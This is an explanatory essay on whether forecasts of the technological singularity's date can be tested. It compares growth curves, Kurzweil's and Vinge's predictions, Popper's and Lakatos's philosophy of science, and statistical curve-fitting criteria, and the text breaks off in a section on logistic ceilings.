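# Can forecasts of the technological singularity's date be tested?

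## What does a forecast of the singularity's date claim?

A technological singularity is a hypothetical period of explosively fast technological progress. In most accounts, the main cause is artificial intelligence, because once AI systems can do the work of AI researchers, each improvement helps produce the next. Many authors have predicted a date for this period, often by fitting a curve to the past values of a quantity that has grown for a long time and extending the curve forward. This method predates the term "singularity". *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), a study of the history of such predictions, cites an early example by the historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 derived a "Law of Acceleration" from the doubling rate of coal extraction.

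Writers have since used "singularity" to mean different things. In *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2010), Sandberg counted nine meanings and found three main groups: an intelligence explosion, a horizon beyond which prediction fails, and accelerating change. Infinite progress, the meaning closest to the mathematical one, is outside these groups. A forecast of when one of these four will happen does not give a date for the other three.

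### Four meanings of one word

The intelligence explosion is an argument about machine design. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, though later writers usually date it to 1965), Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design better machines, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The argument is therefore a causal claim that progress would speed up through a feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI systems. Good's date was for the machine that starts the loop. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build it in the twentieth century, but no one did.

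Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, quoted Good's argument and added a claim about knowledge, that the singularity is a point where "our models must be discarded". Vinge was a mathematician who also wrote science fiction, and he took part of his evidence from the genre. Science-fiction writers had once set their galactic empires millions of years ahead, but now their most careful extrapolations ran into something unknowable much sooner. Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence were created before 2005 or after 2030, basing these dates on the steady trend in computer hardware. The dates are for the creation of that intelligence, and the failure of prediction would follow from it.

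In *The Singularity Is Near*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2005) describes the singularity as a period in which technology changes so fast that it transforms human life irreversibly. No single machine sets it off. His evidence is a large collection of growth trends. By his count, the rate at which people replace one basic technical approach with another doubles every decade, and the power of information technology doubles about every year. He estimates that the twenty-first century will hold about 20,000 years of progress at the pace of the year 2000. He says explicitly that growth rates will stay finite, though so extreme that unenhanced people would experience a rupture.

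In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function has no finite value, such as x = 0 for the function 1/x. Some growth equations have such a point at a definite date. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) recounts how Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues published one for world population in 1960. Hardly anyone takes the infinity literally. Sandberg compares it with the singularities in theories of gravity, which mark the limits of the theory, because something the equation leaves out will start to matter near the date. In *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, Kendiukhov (2020) still prefers to define the singularity by infinity, because people disagree about which level of machine intelligence would count, and a quantity growing to infinity passes every level they might choose. He calls this the "strong" singularity,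 and uses "weak" for one in which machine intelligence merely exceeds human intelligence.

These claims overlap, but they can come true separately. Suppose that human ability stays constant and machine ability rises by the same amount every year. Machines eventually surpass people, and forecasters may well be unable to predict what happens after that, but progress has not accelerated. Sandberg calls this a linear takeover. Technology could also accelerate for decades without producing a superhuman mind. Vinge considered that case and did not call it a singularity, since it would bring only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". Population can also follow a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date without any AI.

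A feedback loop like Good's need not lead to infinity either. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) proves that it does so only if infinitely many rounds of improvement fit into a finite time. If every new generation of AI takes at least a month to design and train, only finitely many generations arrive before any given date. The level of intelligence then stays finite as long as each round brings a finite gain, however large. Vinge's and Kurzweil's views are also hard to reconcile, because Kurzweil holds that present-day thinking can yield meaningful insights into life after the singularity, while Vinge describes a point where all models fail.

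The ambiguity affects current disputes. In October 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, told an audience at the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank that "the singularity is here", according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion* (2026). He was referring to AI's growing role in scientific research and to a loop in which better AI helps people make discoveries that allow still better AI. In July, *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, had answered similar announcements by the executives Sam Altman and Elon Musk. Marcus considered several definitions, including growth beyond human control and the merger of people with AI, and found that the world met none of them. He added that, as far as he knew, none of the executives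 had defined the term. Clark and Marcus could both be right, since such a loop could have started while people can still switch the machines off.

### One equation, three curves

The growth curves behind most dated forecasts are easiest to compare through one equation:

dA/dt = cA^(1+ε)

Here A is the level of whatever the forecaster measures, and dA/dt is how fast it rises. The constant c sets the overall pace, and the feedback exponent ε (epsilon) is how strongly growth depends on the level already reached. Sandberg and Kendiukhov both use this equation, with different letters. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, g = cA^ε, and the curves differ in how that rate changes as A rises.

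If ε = 0, the growth rate is constant and growth is exponential. A quantity that grows at 10 percent a year, compounded continuously, doubles every 6.9 years however large it becomes, and it does not become infinite at any date. An exponential curve has the same shape everywhere, so the "knee of the curve" after which Kurzweil says an exponential trend turns explosive depends on the scale of the graph. To date a singularity with this curve, a forecaster has to choose a threshold on other grounds.

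With ε above zero the growth rate climbs along with the level, and growth is hyperbolic. Take ε = 0.5 and a current rate of 10 percent. By the time A has quadrupled, the rate has doubled to 20 percent. The first doubling of A takes 5.9 years, the next 4.1, the next 2.9, and each later one takes about 71 percent as long as the one before. Added together, these shrinking intervals never exceed 20 years, so infinitely many doublings fit into 20 years. The blow-up date, written t*, follows from solving the equation:

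A^(−ε) = A₀^(−ε) − εct

A₀ is today's level. The right-hand side falls at a steady pace and reaches zero at t = 1/(εcA₀^ε), where A becomes infinite. Since cA₀^ε is today's growth rate g, the date, counted in years from today, is

t* = 1/(εg)

At a growth rate of 10 percent, the blow-up is 10 years away if the exponent is 1, 20 years away if it is 0.5, and 100 years away if it is 0.1.

The logistic curve, or S-curve, needs one addition to exponential growth, a ceiling K:

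dA/dt = cA(K − A)

While A is small the bracket hardly changes, and the growth looks exponential. As A nears K the bracket shrinks towards zero and growth stops. A ceiling might come from scarce resources or, as Sandberg suggests for knowledge, from a finite stock of useful facts to discover. Some writers instead use "singularity" to mean the midpoint of this curve, where acceleration turns into deceleration.

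The table starts all three curves at a level of 1 and a growth rate of 10 percent a year.

| Years from now | Exponential (ε = 0) | Hyperbolic (ε = 0.5) | Logistic (ceiling of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.22 | 1.23 | 1.22 |
| 5 | 1.65 | 1.78 | 1.62 |
| 10 | 2.72 | 4.00 | 2.52 |
| 15 | 4.48 | 16.0 | 3.70 |
| 19 | 6.69 | 400 | 4.78 |
| 20 | 7.39 | infinite | 5.06 |
| 40 | 54.6 | no value | 9.04 |

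Doubling times can also shrink without any blow-up. Growth with shrinking doubling times is called superexponential, and hyperbolic growth is only one kind. Kurzweil often finds "double" exponential growth, in which the growth rate grows exponentially. Kendiukhov obtains the same curve when the growth rate depends on the logarithm of A instead of a power of A. This curve eventually exceeds any ordinary exponential but is finite at every date. Evidence that growth is speeding up is therefore not yet evidence that it will become infinite at some date.

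Kendiukhov also gives an example in which one model produces separate dates for the weak and the strong singularity. He takes processor performance as a crude measure of machine intelligence and assumes that it doubles every 18 months and that human intelligence is 100 times greater at the start. As long as people do the engineering, growth is exponential, and machines match human intelligence after about ten years. From then on machines design machines, and the exponent jumps from 0 to 1. With a growth rate of 46 percent, the formula 1/(εg) puts the blow-up a little over two years later. He offers the numbers only as an illustration, and the factor of 100 is close to a guess, but each further factor of ten adds only about five years to the date.

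### The five parts of a dated forecast

To arrive at a year, a forecaster has to choose a quantity to measure, the data on it, a curve to fit, a threshold that counts as the singularity, and a date or probability to state. In Kurzweil's best-known forecast, the main quantity is computing power. The data include a record of its price that goes back over a century, and the curve is exponential or faster, with a doubling about every year. The threshold is machine intelligence a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today, and the date is 2045.

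The threshold is the hardest of these choices to defend. The research group AI Impacts found it unclear why the singularity should require a factor of a billion, when the developments Kurzweil expects in the early 2030s would already seem disruptive enough. At one doubling a year, a quantity grows about a thousandfold in ten years, so lowering the threshold from a billion to a million would make the date a decade earlier.

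An invented example lets us change one part of a forecast at a time. In this example, an index of engineering problems that AI systems have solved has forty years of records, up to the start of 2026, and has grown at 10 percent a year. A forecaster fits an exponential curve to the records and declares that the singularity comes when the index reaches 100 times its present level. She gives 2072 as the year when she thinks the odds that it has happened will be even.

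| Part | In the forecast | Changed to | New date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Index of solved problems, growing 10% a year | Computing power per dollar, growing 35% a year | 2039 |
| Data | Forty years of records | The last ten years only, with growth of 15% a year | 2056 |
| Curve | Exponential | Hyperbolic, ε = 0.5 | 2044 |
| Curve | Exponential | Logistic, with a ceiling of 10 times today's level | Never |
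| Threshold | 100 times today's level | 1,000 times today's level | 2095 |
| Probability | Even odds | One chance in ten | 2065 |

The last row assumes that she considers every growth rate between 8 and 12 percent equally likely. On the same assumption, she would give a 90 percent chance of a singularity by 2080. That fifteen-year spread reflects her uncertainty about the growth rate but not about the curve. A different curve could move the date by 28 years or yield no date at all.

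How much the definition of a singularity affects the forecast date also depends on the choice of curve. On the exponential curve, raising the threshold from a hundredfold to a thousandfold delays the date by 23 years. On the hyperbolic curve, the same change delays it by less than a year and a half, and the curve reaches infinity only two years after the hundredfold mark. Someone who has settled on a hyperbola can therefore leave the definition vague without changing the date much.

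A forecast is testable if it rules out something that people could observe. Underdetermination occurs when the available evidence fits two or more rival hypotheses about equally well, as two years of rough measurements would fit all three curves in the first table.

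## Can such a forecast be tested at all?

Whether anyone could refute a forecast depends first on its logical form. Karl Popper, a twentieth-century philosopher of science, counted a theory as scientific only if some possible observation would contradict it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that he relied on a difference between proving and refuting. For example, the law of conservation of energy implies that there are no perpetual-motion machines. One working machine would refute the law, but no number of failed machines could prove it. By contrast, one working machine would prove the claim that a perpetual-motion machine exists somewhere, but no search could refute that claim, because the machine might be somewhere nobody has looked.

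"A singularity will occur" is an existence claim with no deadline. No amount of waiting can refute it, because a singularity could still occur later.

### Three ways to state the forecast

In the earlier example of an invented index of solved engineering problems, the forecaster counts a hundredfold rise from the 2026 level as the singularity. She could state her expectation in three ways.

Suppose a forecaster says that an index will one day reach 100 times its present level. If it gets there in 2090, she was right, but if it has only tripled by then, or collapses in 2200, she can still say that the day will come. *Making AI Inevitable* finds this attitude in an article Vinge published in 1983, ten years before his better-known paper. In it, he was surer that the singularity would come than of how it would come.

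A reading of 60 on the last day of 2045 would refute the forecast that "the index will reach 100 times its present level by the end of 2045." No earlier reading can do so by itself. If the index stood at 16 at the end of 2041, the forecast could still come true, since the hyperbola in the table of growth curves rises from 16 to 400 in four years. To reject the forecast in 2041, a critic has to add an assumption about how fast the index can grow. At least one deadline of this type has already passed. Henry Adams, the historian who extrapolated from coal, wrote in 1909 that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

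Suppose a forecaster says there is a 40 percent chance that the index will reach 100 times its present level by the end of 2045. Neither outcome would contradict this forecast, because it also implies a 60 percent chance that the index will fall short. I. J. Good's forecast had the same form. He said an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built in the twentieth century. None was built, which is evidence against his forecast but does not strictly refute it.

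Probabilistic forecasts can still be judged against each other. Suppose our forecaster gives an event a 40 percent chance and a rival gives it 5 percent. If the event happens, she gave that outcome eight times the probability he did, and if it doesn't, he gave that outcome about 1.6 times the probability she did. A long record would be a better test, because about 40 of every 100 events to which she gives 40 percent should occur. But the singularity is one event, and AI milestones tend to come early or late together, so a hundred of them would not be a hundred separate trials. Scoring rules, which turn such records into points, do not remove that difficulty.

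All three versions also require people to agree on whether the event has happened. Popper compared scientists accepting an observation to a jury reaching a verdict: both follow agreed rules, and the decision can be reopened. He also insisted that scientists settle in advance which observations would count as a refutation. This is easy when the forecast is for a number on an index, but not when it is only for a "singularity", so Clark could announce the singularity's arrival in the same year that Marcus denied it.

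### What a missed date refutes

Suppose that the deadline passes and everyone agrees that nothing happened. Something in the forecast was wrong, but logic does not tell us what. Philosophers call this the Duhem-Quine problem, after the physicist Pierre Duhem and the philosopher W. V. Quine. Newton's laws alone do not tell an astronomer what she will see tonight. She also needs the positions, masses and speeds of the planets, and if the prediction fails, any of these could be at fault. The forecast for 2045 has the same structure:

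The singularity will come by 2045 if the growth law holds, the data are right, the threshold is in the right place, and no war or regulation interrupts research.

If the singularity does not come, at least one of the four conditions is false, but someone who believes the growth law can blame any of the other three.

The miss should lower confidence in the growth law more if the other assumptions were more secure. Suppose someone gives the growth law a 50 percent chance of being true and each of the other three assumptions an 80 percent chance, treats all four as independent, and expects the singularity by 2045 only if all four hold. If 2045 passes without a singularity, her probability for the growth law should fall from 50 percent to 33 percent. If she had been 95 percent sure of each of the other three, it should fall to 12 percent. If she had confirmed all three, it should fall to zero.

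These assumptions also cover the measuring instrument. Lakatos (1968), in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, imagined radio-telescope observations of a distant star's satellites that contradict the best theory of gravity. Physicists could reject either that theory or the theory of radio-optics on which the telescope depends. Similarly, a forecaster whose index flattens can conclude either that progress has slowed or that the index no longer has problems hard enough to measure further progress.

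Lakatos added that theories usually carry a hidden clause, "other things being equal". Forecasters can at least state theirs, as Vinge did in 2012 when he wrote that, barring technological surprises and disasters such as nuclear war, he expected automation to take over more and more human abilities. Nuclear war is a good exception because anyone can tell whether it has happened, but "technological surprises" could excuse almost any failed forecast.

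### When is a later date a legitimate revision?

Scientists often keep a theory after a failed prediction, and sometimes they are right to. When Uranus strayed from the orbit Newton's theory predicted, two astronomers kept the theory and changed an auxiliary assumption, the number of planets. They calculated where an unseen planet would have to be, and observers in Berlin found Neptune there. Mercury also strayed from its predicted orbit, but no unseen body explained the motion. Astronomers tolerated the anomaly for decades, until Einstein's theory accounted for it.

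Lakatos wanted a standard that would allow such patience without excusing everything, so he judged a whole series of theories, which he called a research programme. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), the theories in a programme share a hard core that its supporters refuse to give up. Around it is a "protective belt" of auxiliary assumptions, which they adjust when predictions fail. The programme is progressive if each adjustment leads to new predictions and some of these come true. It is degenerating if the adjustments only explain failures after the event, or if the new predictions keep failing. Lakatos's example of a degenerating programme was Marxism. Marxists had predicted that the working class would become poorer, and when living standards rose, they devised a theory of imperialism to explain why.

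To meet this standard, a forecaster who postpones the singularity needs to add a claim that people can check. Changing only the year from 2045 to 2065 makes her theory rule out less, because every history that fits the earlier deadline also fits the later one. If she blames a shortage of electricity for data centres, she should find that the index kept its old pace wherever power was plentiful, and she should predict that it will recover elsewhere once new power stations open. If she says only that the problem was harder than expected, she protects her theory without adding anything that can be tested.

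New data can also move a date legitimately. With an exponent ε of 0.5 and growth g of 10 percent in 2026, the hyperbolic formula t* = 1/(εg) puts the blow-up 20 years later, in 2046. If better records show that growth in 2026 was 8 percent, the date moves to 2051, and the corrected equation gives a new prediction, that growth will reach 16 percent by the middle of 2038.

Now suppose that the original figure was correct, and that in 2036 the forecaster again measures growth of 10 percent. Her formula now gives 2056. In 2046 she measures 10 percent again, and the date moves to 2066. Each calculation is correct, but the predicted singularity stays twenty years away. Her equation implies that growth should have doubled to 20 percent by 2036, so the first postponement was already evidence that the growth was exponential and had no blow-up date.

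Lakatos set no limit on how long a research programme may go without success. Copernicus's theory implied that the nearest stars should seem to shift as the Earth moves around the Sun, but astronomers did not detect the shift until 1838, almost three centuries after he published. A singularity forecaster could cite this case to ask for similar patience, but it supports her only if her theory has other successes in the meantime, as Copernican astronomy did.

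### Trends, laws and future knowledge

Popper doubted that anyone could make forecasts like these scientifically. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) he attacked what he called historicism, the belief that history necessarily moves towards a definite end. His main target was Marxism, but two of his arguments also apply to forecasts that extrapolate from past technological progress.

One argument is that a trend is not a law. Under a law, a certain result follows whenever certain conditions hold. A trend is a fact about one stretch of history, such as the index growing 10 percent a year for forty years, and it lasts only as long as the conditions that produced it. Astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead because they combine laws with the knowledge that the solar system is isolated and repeats its motions, but society is neither isolated nor repetitive. The Stanford Encyclopedia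 of Philosophy quotes Popper's remark that people confuse trends with laws, and his example of such a trend is technical progress.

Unlike a forecast of an eclipse, a forecast of the singularity can affect what it predicts. *Making AI Inevitable* argues that belief in a coming transformation creates pressure to get there first. If companies invest more because they believe a forecast, and progress then speeds up, the forecast may come true without showing that its growth law was right.

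Kurzweil calls his generalisation the Law of Accelerating Returns. He accepts that each technology follows an S-curve and levels off. In his view, the steady exponential growth appears across the succession of technologies, each of which builds on earlier ones, and he traces it back to the first chemical structures after the Big Bang. A longer record does not weaken Popper's objection, since billions of years of a trend are still one history. To turn the trend into a law, Kurzweil would have to explain why a new S-curve always begins when an old one flattens, and under what conditions it would not.

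So this argument applies fully to forecasts of rates that rest only on a fitted curve. It does not apply to conditional forecasts. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, for example, says a posthuman future depends on current trends continuing and on superintelligence being technically feasible. He considers both conditions likely but not guaranteed. Popper could accept such a claim, but nobody can get a date from it without evidence that the conditions will hold. That evidence is especially hard to find for an intelligence explosion, because the conditions change at its start, when machines take over research from people. In Kendiukhov's illustration, the feedback exponent jumps from 0 to 1 at that moment, so even a long and accurate record of growth under human researchers would not contain the new value.

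Popper's other argument, according to an article in Mises Wire, is that nobody can predict the course of history, because the growth of knowledge influences it and nobody can predict that growth by rational methods. The argument depends mainly on the claim that the growth of knowledge is unpredictable. As the philosopher McDonough summarises it, the reason is roughly that predicting future knowledge would require people to know something before they came to know it.

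That reason is convincing for particular discoveries. Anyone who could write down in 2026 a proof that mathematicians will find in 2036 would already have found it. But a forecaster can estimate how many proofs mathematicians will publish in 2036 without knowing any of them, much as an insurer can estimate how many houses will burn next year without knowing which ones. The simple version of the argument therefore doesn't rule out forecasts of rates.

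Such a forecast does not entirely escape Popper's argument, because rates depend on discoveries. If the index rises through about 1,000 small solutions a year that arrive independently, chance alone will typically move the yearly count by about 3 percent. If it depends on an average of four breakthroughs a year, chance will move the count by about 50 percent. If human-level AI requires one idea that nobody has had yet, the past rate of discovery may be a poor guide to when someone will have it. Popper's argument is therefore stronger against forecasts that need a specific missing invention than against forecasts of broad quantities that many small advances push up. It also supports Vinge's idea of a horizon, since nobody could say beforehand what superhuman researchers will discover, although people can still estimate when such researchers might arrive.

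### The charge of faith

Some critics go further than Popper and say that belief in the singularity resembles religion, though they do not all mean the same thing by this. Geraci and Robinson describe how the predictions of Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec borrow their structure from Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world. That is a claim about where the ideas came from, and the ideas could still be true.

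"Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic" makes a more direct charge about evidence. Fideism is belief on faith, with little or no evidence. The chapter, by the computer scientist Selmer Bringsjord and two co-authors, appeared in *Singularity Hypotheses*, a 2012 essay collection edited by Eden, Moor and colleagues. It compares the singularity to a miracle because both are momentous, unseen and distant in time. Belief in such an event can rest on a valid argument from premises that are at least probable, on direct perception, or only on faith. Bringsjord and his co-authors looked for such an argument or perception behind the belief that superintelligent machines will arrive within a century.

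They examined Good's argument in a version by the philosopher David Chalmers:

1. People will create AI at the human level.
2. If there is such AI, it will create AI above the human level.
3. If there is AI above the human level, it will create superintelligence.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so the question is whether the premises are true. Bringsjord and his co-authors argued that the first premise is not beyond reasonable doubt, because human minds might process information in ways that no ordinary computer can. They did not consider it even probable. They wrote that a bright toddler used language far better than any machine, and that no computer could write the simple programs that teachers set for beginners. They also complained that nobody had explained what a superhuman machine could compute that people cannot, and they were not impressed by greater speed alone. They concluded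 that believers rely on faith, though the belief might still be true.

In the same volume, Michael Anissimov, a writer on the singularity, replied to the claim about human minds. He argued that cognitive science gives good reason to treat the brain as an ordinary kind of computer, and that those who deny this usually start from the intuition that people are special. Vinge, in his own reply, thought that pure deduction is of little use outside mathematics. He held that science should ideally combine deduction with experiments that "disprove as much as possible as quickly as possible", but conceded that such experiments are rarely available for future technology. He also gave a definition of the kind his critics had asked for. If a machine can pass Turing's test by conversing like a person, the same machine running much faster would be weakly superhuman.

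AI systems now converse fluently and write working programs from a description, so the observations that Bringsjord and his co-authors made in 2012 no longer count against the first premise. This progress does not establish the other two premises. A machine's ability to program well does not show that AI will design better AI without limit, and people still disagree about what superintelligence would consist of.

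The charge of faith also fits some forecasters better than others. *Making AI Inevitable* separates "strong transformationalists", who regard a radical transformation as inevitable, from "weak" ones, who regard it as likely. Kurzweil, who has called the singularity our "destiny", is open to the charge. It does not seem to apply to someone who gives the singularity a 40 percent chance by 2045, because she does not believe that it will happen by then. She still needs to justify choosing 40 percent over a much lower figure, such as 4 percent.

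### Acting before the test

A decisive test of the forecast "by 2045" would come too late for anyone who wants to prepare. People buy insurance before a fire, and the same reasoning can justify precautions against a singularity before anyone can check its forecast date. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance of a loss of 1,000 units, and a precaution would halve that chance. The precaution would reduce the expected loss by 25 units, so it is worth buying for less than that. This calculation can use a rough probability and does not require a confirmed growth law.

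The weak point is where the 5 percent comes from. If the possible loss is large enough, even a tiny, unsupported probability will seem to justify any expense. Bringsjord and his co-authors mention the extreme case, Pascal's Wager, in which an infinite stake makes it prudent to believe in God whatever the evidence. A large stake is a reason to prepare and to look harder for evidence, but it does not make the event more likely. Vinge avoided this confusion in 2012 when he advised planners to consider several scenarios and watch for the symptoms and benchmarks that would show which one is under way.

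### What makes a test severe

Benchmarks are informative only if the scenarios predict different results for them. Nearly any theory of technology predicts that computers will be faster in 2030, so faster computers would not support one theory over another. Popper gave credit only for risky predictions, and his favourite example was Einstein's claim that the Sun bends starlight, which was improbable given the physics of the day. Lakatos likewise looked for predictions that no rival theory makes. In one of his examples, Halley used Newton's theory to predict, decades ahead, when and where his comet would return, with a precision that no rival theory could match.

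A severe test of a singularity forecast therefore requires an intermediate prediction that the forecaster makes in advance and that rival hypotheses do not share. For example, if all three curves in the table of growth curves start in 2026, annual growth in 2036 should be 20 percent on the hyperbola, still 10 percent on the exponential, and about 8 percent on the logistic curve.

The believer in the hyperbola could publish the terms of a test now. She could predict growth of about 20 percent in 2036 and agree to give up the hyperbola if growth is below 15 percent. She could also name the people who will measure the index and declare the test void if a major war or a legal ban on AI research comes first. These terms would leave her few excuses, and the result would arrive ten years before her blow-up date. Lakatos would warn against treating one failure as final, since she might still find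 a fault in the index. But she would need independent evidence of the fault, and the believer in exponential growth would meanwhile have made a successful prediction that she had ruled out.

The test also requires precise measurements. If each yearly reading of the index can be off by 2 percent, the growth rate calculated from two readings can typically be off by about 3 percentage points. That is precise enough to distinguish 20 percent growth from 10 percent, but not 10 percent from 8. These measurements could therefore refute the hyperbola in 2036, but they would not show whether growth will continue forever or level off at a ceiling.

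## Why do curves that agree about the past disagree about the date?

A forecaster with only early readings cannot tell whether the curve is exponential, hyperbolic or logistic. Whether later readings would help her depends on the kind of underdetermination she faces.

Underdetermination is permanent if two hypotheses make the same predictions about everything anyone could ever observe. The usual example comes from Newton, who believed in absolute space. His laws give the same motions whether the solar system is at rest in that space or drifts through it at a constant speed, so no measurement of those motions could reveal the drift. Underdetermination is transient if the hypotheses fit today's evidence equally well but predict different observations later.

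The tie between two rival growth curves is temporary, since curves with different futures will eventually differ by more than the measurement error. But waiting never leaves just one curve, because someone can always draw another that fits every reading so far and bends next year. Two curves may also take so long to separate that the predicted event comes first. A forecaster therefore needs to compare how soon the plausible curves will separate with how far away their predicted dates are.

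### A worked example

Take a quantity that doubles every 4.5 months today. Its growth rate g is ln 2 divided by 4.5, or 0.154 a month. The growth equation introduced earlier gives its level t months from now, for any feedback exponent ε above zero:

A(t) = A₀(1 − εgt)^(−1/ε)

When ε = 0, the level is A₀e^(gt), the ordinary exponential. In the table, all three curves have a level of 100 and the same growth rate today.

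| Months from now | Exponential (ε = 0) | Hyperbolic (ε = 0.1) | Hyperbolic (ε = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −36 | 0.39 | 1.2 | 5.4 |
| −24 | 2.5 | 4.3 | 10.3 |
| −12 | 15.7 | 18.3 | 25.1 |
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 12 | 635 | 772 | 2,883 |
| Blow-up | never | in 65 months | in 16 months |

A year ago the curve with ε = 0.1 stood only about 16 percent above the exponential, although one of them becomes infinite in five and a half years and the other never does. The reason is easiest to see in the logarithm of the level:

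ln A(t) = ln A₀ + gt + ε(gt)²/2 + …

The first two terms are the exponential. The exponent ε appears only in the third and later terms, which are small in the recent past and get smaller with each term. The time until the blow-up is 1/(εg). Halving ε therefore roughly halves the gap between the curves over the past year and doubles the time until the blow-up.

If each reading is typically off by 10 percent, the ratio between two readings is typically off by about 14 percent. That is almost as large as the gap, so we could not tell the two curves apart from one reading taken a year ago and one taken today. Estimates of AI time horizons, the lengths of the tasks that AI systems can complete, are much less precise than that.

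The curves are harder to tell apart in practice than the table suggests, because the table assumes that the forecaster knows today's level and growth rate exactly. She actually has to estimate both from the same readings. An exponential with a doubling time of 4.9 months stays within 2 percent of the ε = 0.1 hyperbola throughout the past year. Even the ε = 0.4 hyperbola, which reaches infinity in only 16 months, stays within 5 percent of an exponential that doubles every six months. The forecaster would therefore have to detect a slight bend in the readings. If they had independent errors of 10 percent, she would need about 350 readings from that year before the bend due to ε = 0.1 was twice its standard error.

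A longer record makes the bend much easier to detect. Over three years, fewer than ten equally rough readings would be enough, because the bend grows with the square of the time covered. But this works only if ε stayed constant, and it may have risen once AI systems began to contribute seriously to AI research. If it did, the forecaster may have to choose between a recent record that is too short and a longer one that no longer applies. More readings also don't help if they share the same error, for example because every test in the index has become easier in the same way.

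A fairly good estimate of ε doesn't settle the date either. If the readings give ε = 0.1 ± 0.1, the blow-up is at least 32 months away and may never come.

### What a good fit is worth

Formal statistical methods for choosing between curves consider more than how closely each one fits the data. The hyperbolic equation includes the exponential as the case ε = 0, so its best fit with ε left free is always at least as close as the best exponential fit. If closeness were the only standard, the hyperbolic equation would be chosen even when the true growth was exponential, because the extra parameter would let it fit some of the errors in the readings.

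Philosophers call the choice of a formula the curve-fitting problem. On the traditional view, the data cannot settle it, and people have to rely on prior probabilities, simplicity or background theory. Forster and Sober (1994), in *How to Tell When Simpler, More Unified, or Less Ad Hoc Theories*, argued that the data can do more. They drew on a theorem by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike, which uses the data to estimate how accurately each family of curves will predict. The resulting score is the Akaike information criterion, or AIC. The Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, has a similar form:

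AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L

Here k is the number of adjustable parameters, n is the number of readings, and L is the probability that the best-fitting curve of the family gives to the data. Lower scores are better. An extra parameter improves the AIC only if it raises ln L by more than 1, and improves the BIC only if it raises ln L by more than half of ln n, which is a stricter condition with eight or more readings. A third method, cross-validation, has no explicit penalty for extra parameters. The analyst withholds some of the readings, fits each curve to the rest, and checks how well each curve predicts the withheld readings.

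No method is best in every case. Forster (2002), in *The new science of simplicity*, compared them by how accurately they predict. BIC does better when an extra parameter brings the formula hardly any closer to the truth, and AIC does better when the parameter improves the formula enough to outweigh the error added by estimating it. To choose between the methods, a forecaster would already have to know whether ε matters, which is what she wanted to find out.

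In the worked example, AIC could hardly help her tell whether ε is 0.1 or zero. With thirteen monthly readings and errors of 10 percent, AIC would favour a free ε about 20 percent of the time if the true value is 0.1, and about 16 percent of the time, by chance alone, if it is zero. She would usually settle on the exponential in either case.

Better data would make the choice of curve more reliable within the range of the data, but a forecast goes beyond that range. AIC estimates how well a fitted curve would predict new readings taken under the same conditions, such as a second laboratory's measurements of the past twelve months. The hyperbola and the exponential that stay within 2 percent of each other over those months could both predict the second laboratory's results very well, but they will differ by a factor of about 20 three years from now.

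Cross-validation comes closer to a real test if the analyst withholds the latest readings instead of random ones, because each curve is then tested on readings later than those used to fit it. But this tests the curves only over the withheld period. One month ahead, the exponential and the ε = 0.1 hyperbola in the table differ by about 0.1 percent.

In *Sigmoids behaving badly*, Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) quote a warning from the forecasting specialists Nigel Meade and Towhidul Islam. In 1998, Meade and Islam simulated data from growth processes they had written themselves and found that measures of fit were an inadequate guide to which process had produced the data.

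Simplicity does not tell us which curve to choose either. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity in the Philosophy of Science* explains that a theory may be simpler because it has fewer adjustable parameters or because it gives a more unified explanation. An exponential has two parameters, a level and a rate. The hyperbola A = C/(t* − t), with ε fixed at 1, also has two, so counting parameters gives no reason to prefer either curve. A believer in an intelligence explosion might add that a single feedback loop unifies the explanation of past and future growth. A critic might answer that every known feedback loop eventually runs into a limit. They disagree about what causes the growth and whether that cause will last, and neither a score nor a parameter count is evidence about that.

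### How high is the ceiling?

A critic who expects growth to reach a limit has the same difficulty locating it. In the logistic equation, the percentage growth rate is c(K − A), which falls in a straight line as the level A rises and reaches zero at the ceiling K. To find the ceiling, a forecaster has to measure how fast the growth rate falls as A rises and extend the line to zero.

Suppose again that the quantity is growing at 15.4 percent a month today. If the ceiling is ten times today's level, the monthly growth rate a year ago was 16.9 percent. If the ceiling is a hundred times today's level, the rate was 15.5 percent, and if it is a thousand times, the rate was about a hundredth of a percentage point higher than it is today. The midpoint of the curve, where growth in absolute terms starts to slow, is 13, 30 or 45 months away, depending on which of these ceilings is right. Even the curve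 with the lowest ceiling, which should be the easiest to detect, stays within about 1 percent of an ordinary exponential over the past year.

Sandberg and colleagues explain that any S-curve combines a growth term, which dominates early, with a damping term, which dominates late. Early readings therefore contain a lot of information about the growth term and almost none about the damping. Sandberg and colleagues cite an analysis by Daly and others in which the fit was at first sensitive to the growth rate and largely insensitive to the ceiling. After the midpoint, new data fixed the ceiling but added little about the growth rate.

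A parameter is identifiable if an unlimited number of observations would determine its value. In a true logistic curve, the ceiling is identifiable even from early data, because three exact measurements determine the whole curve. But it is only weakly identifiable, because small errors in those measurements produce enormous errors in the estimated ceiling.

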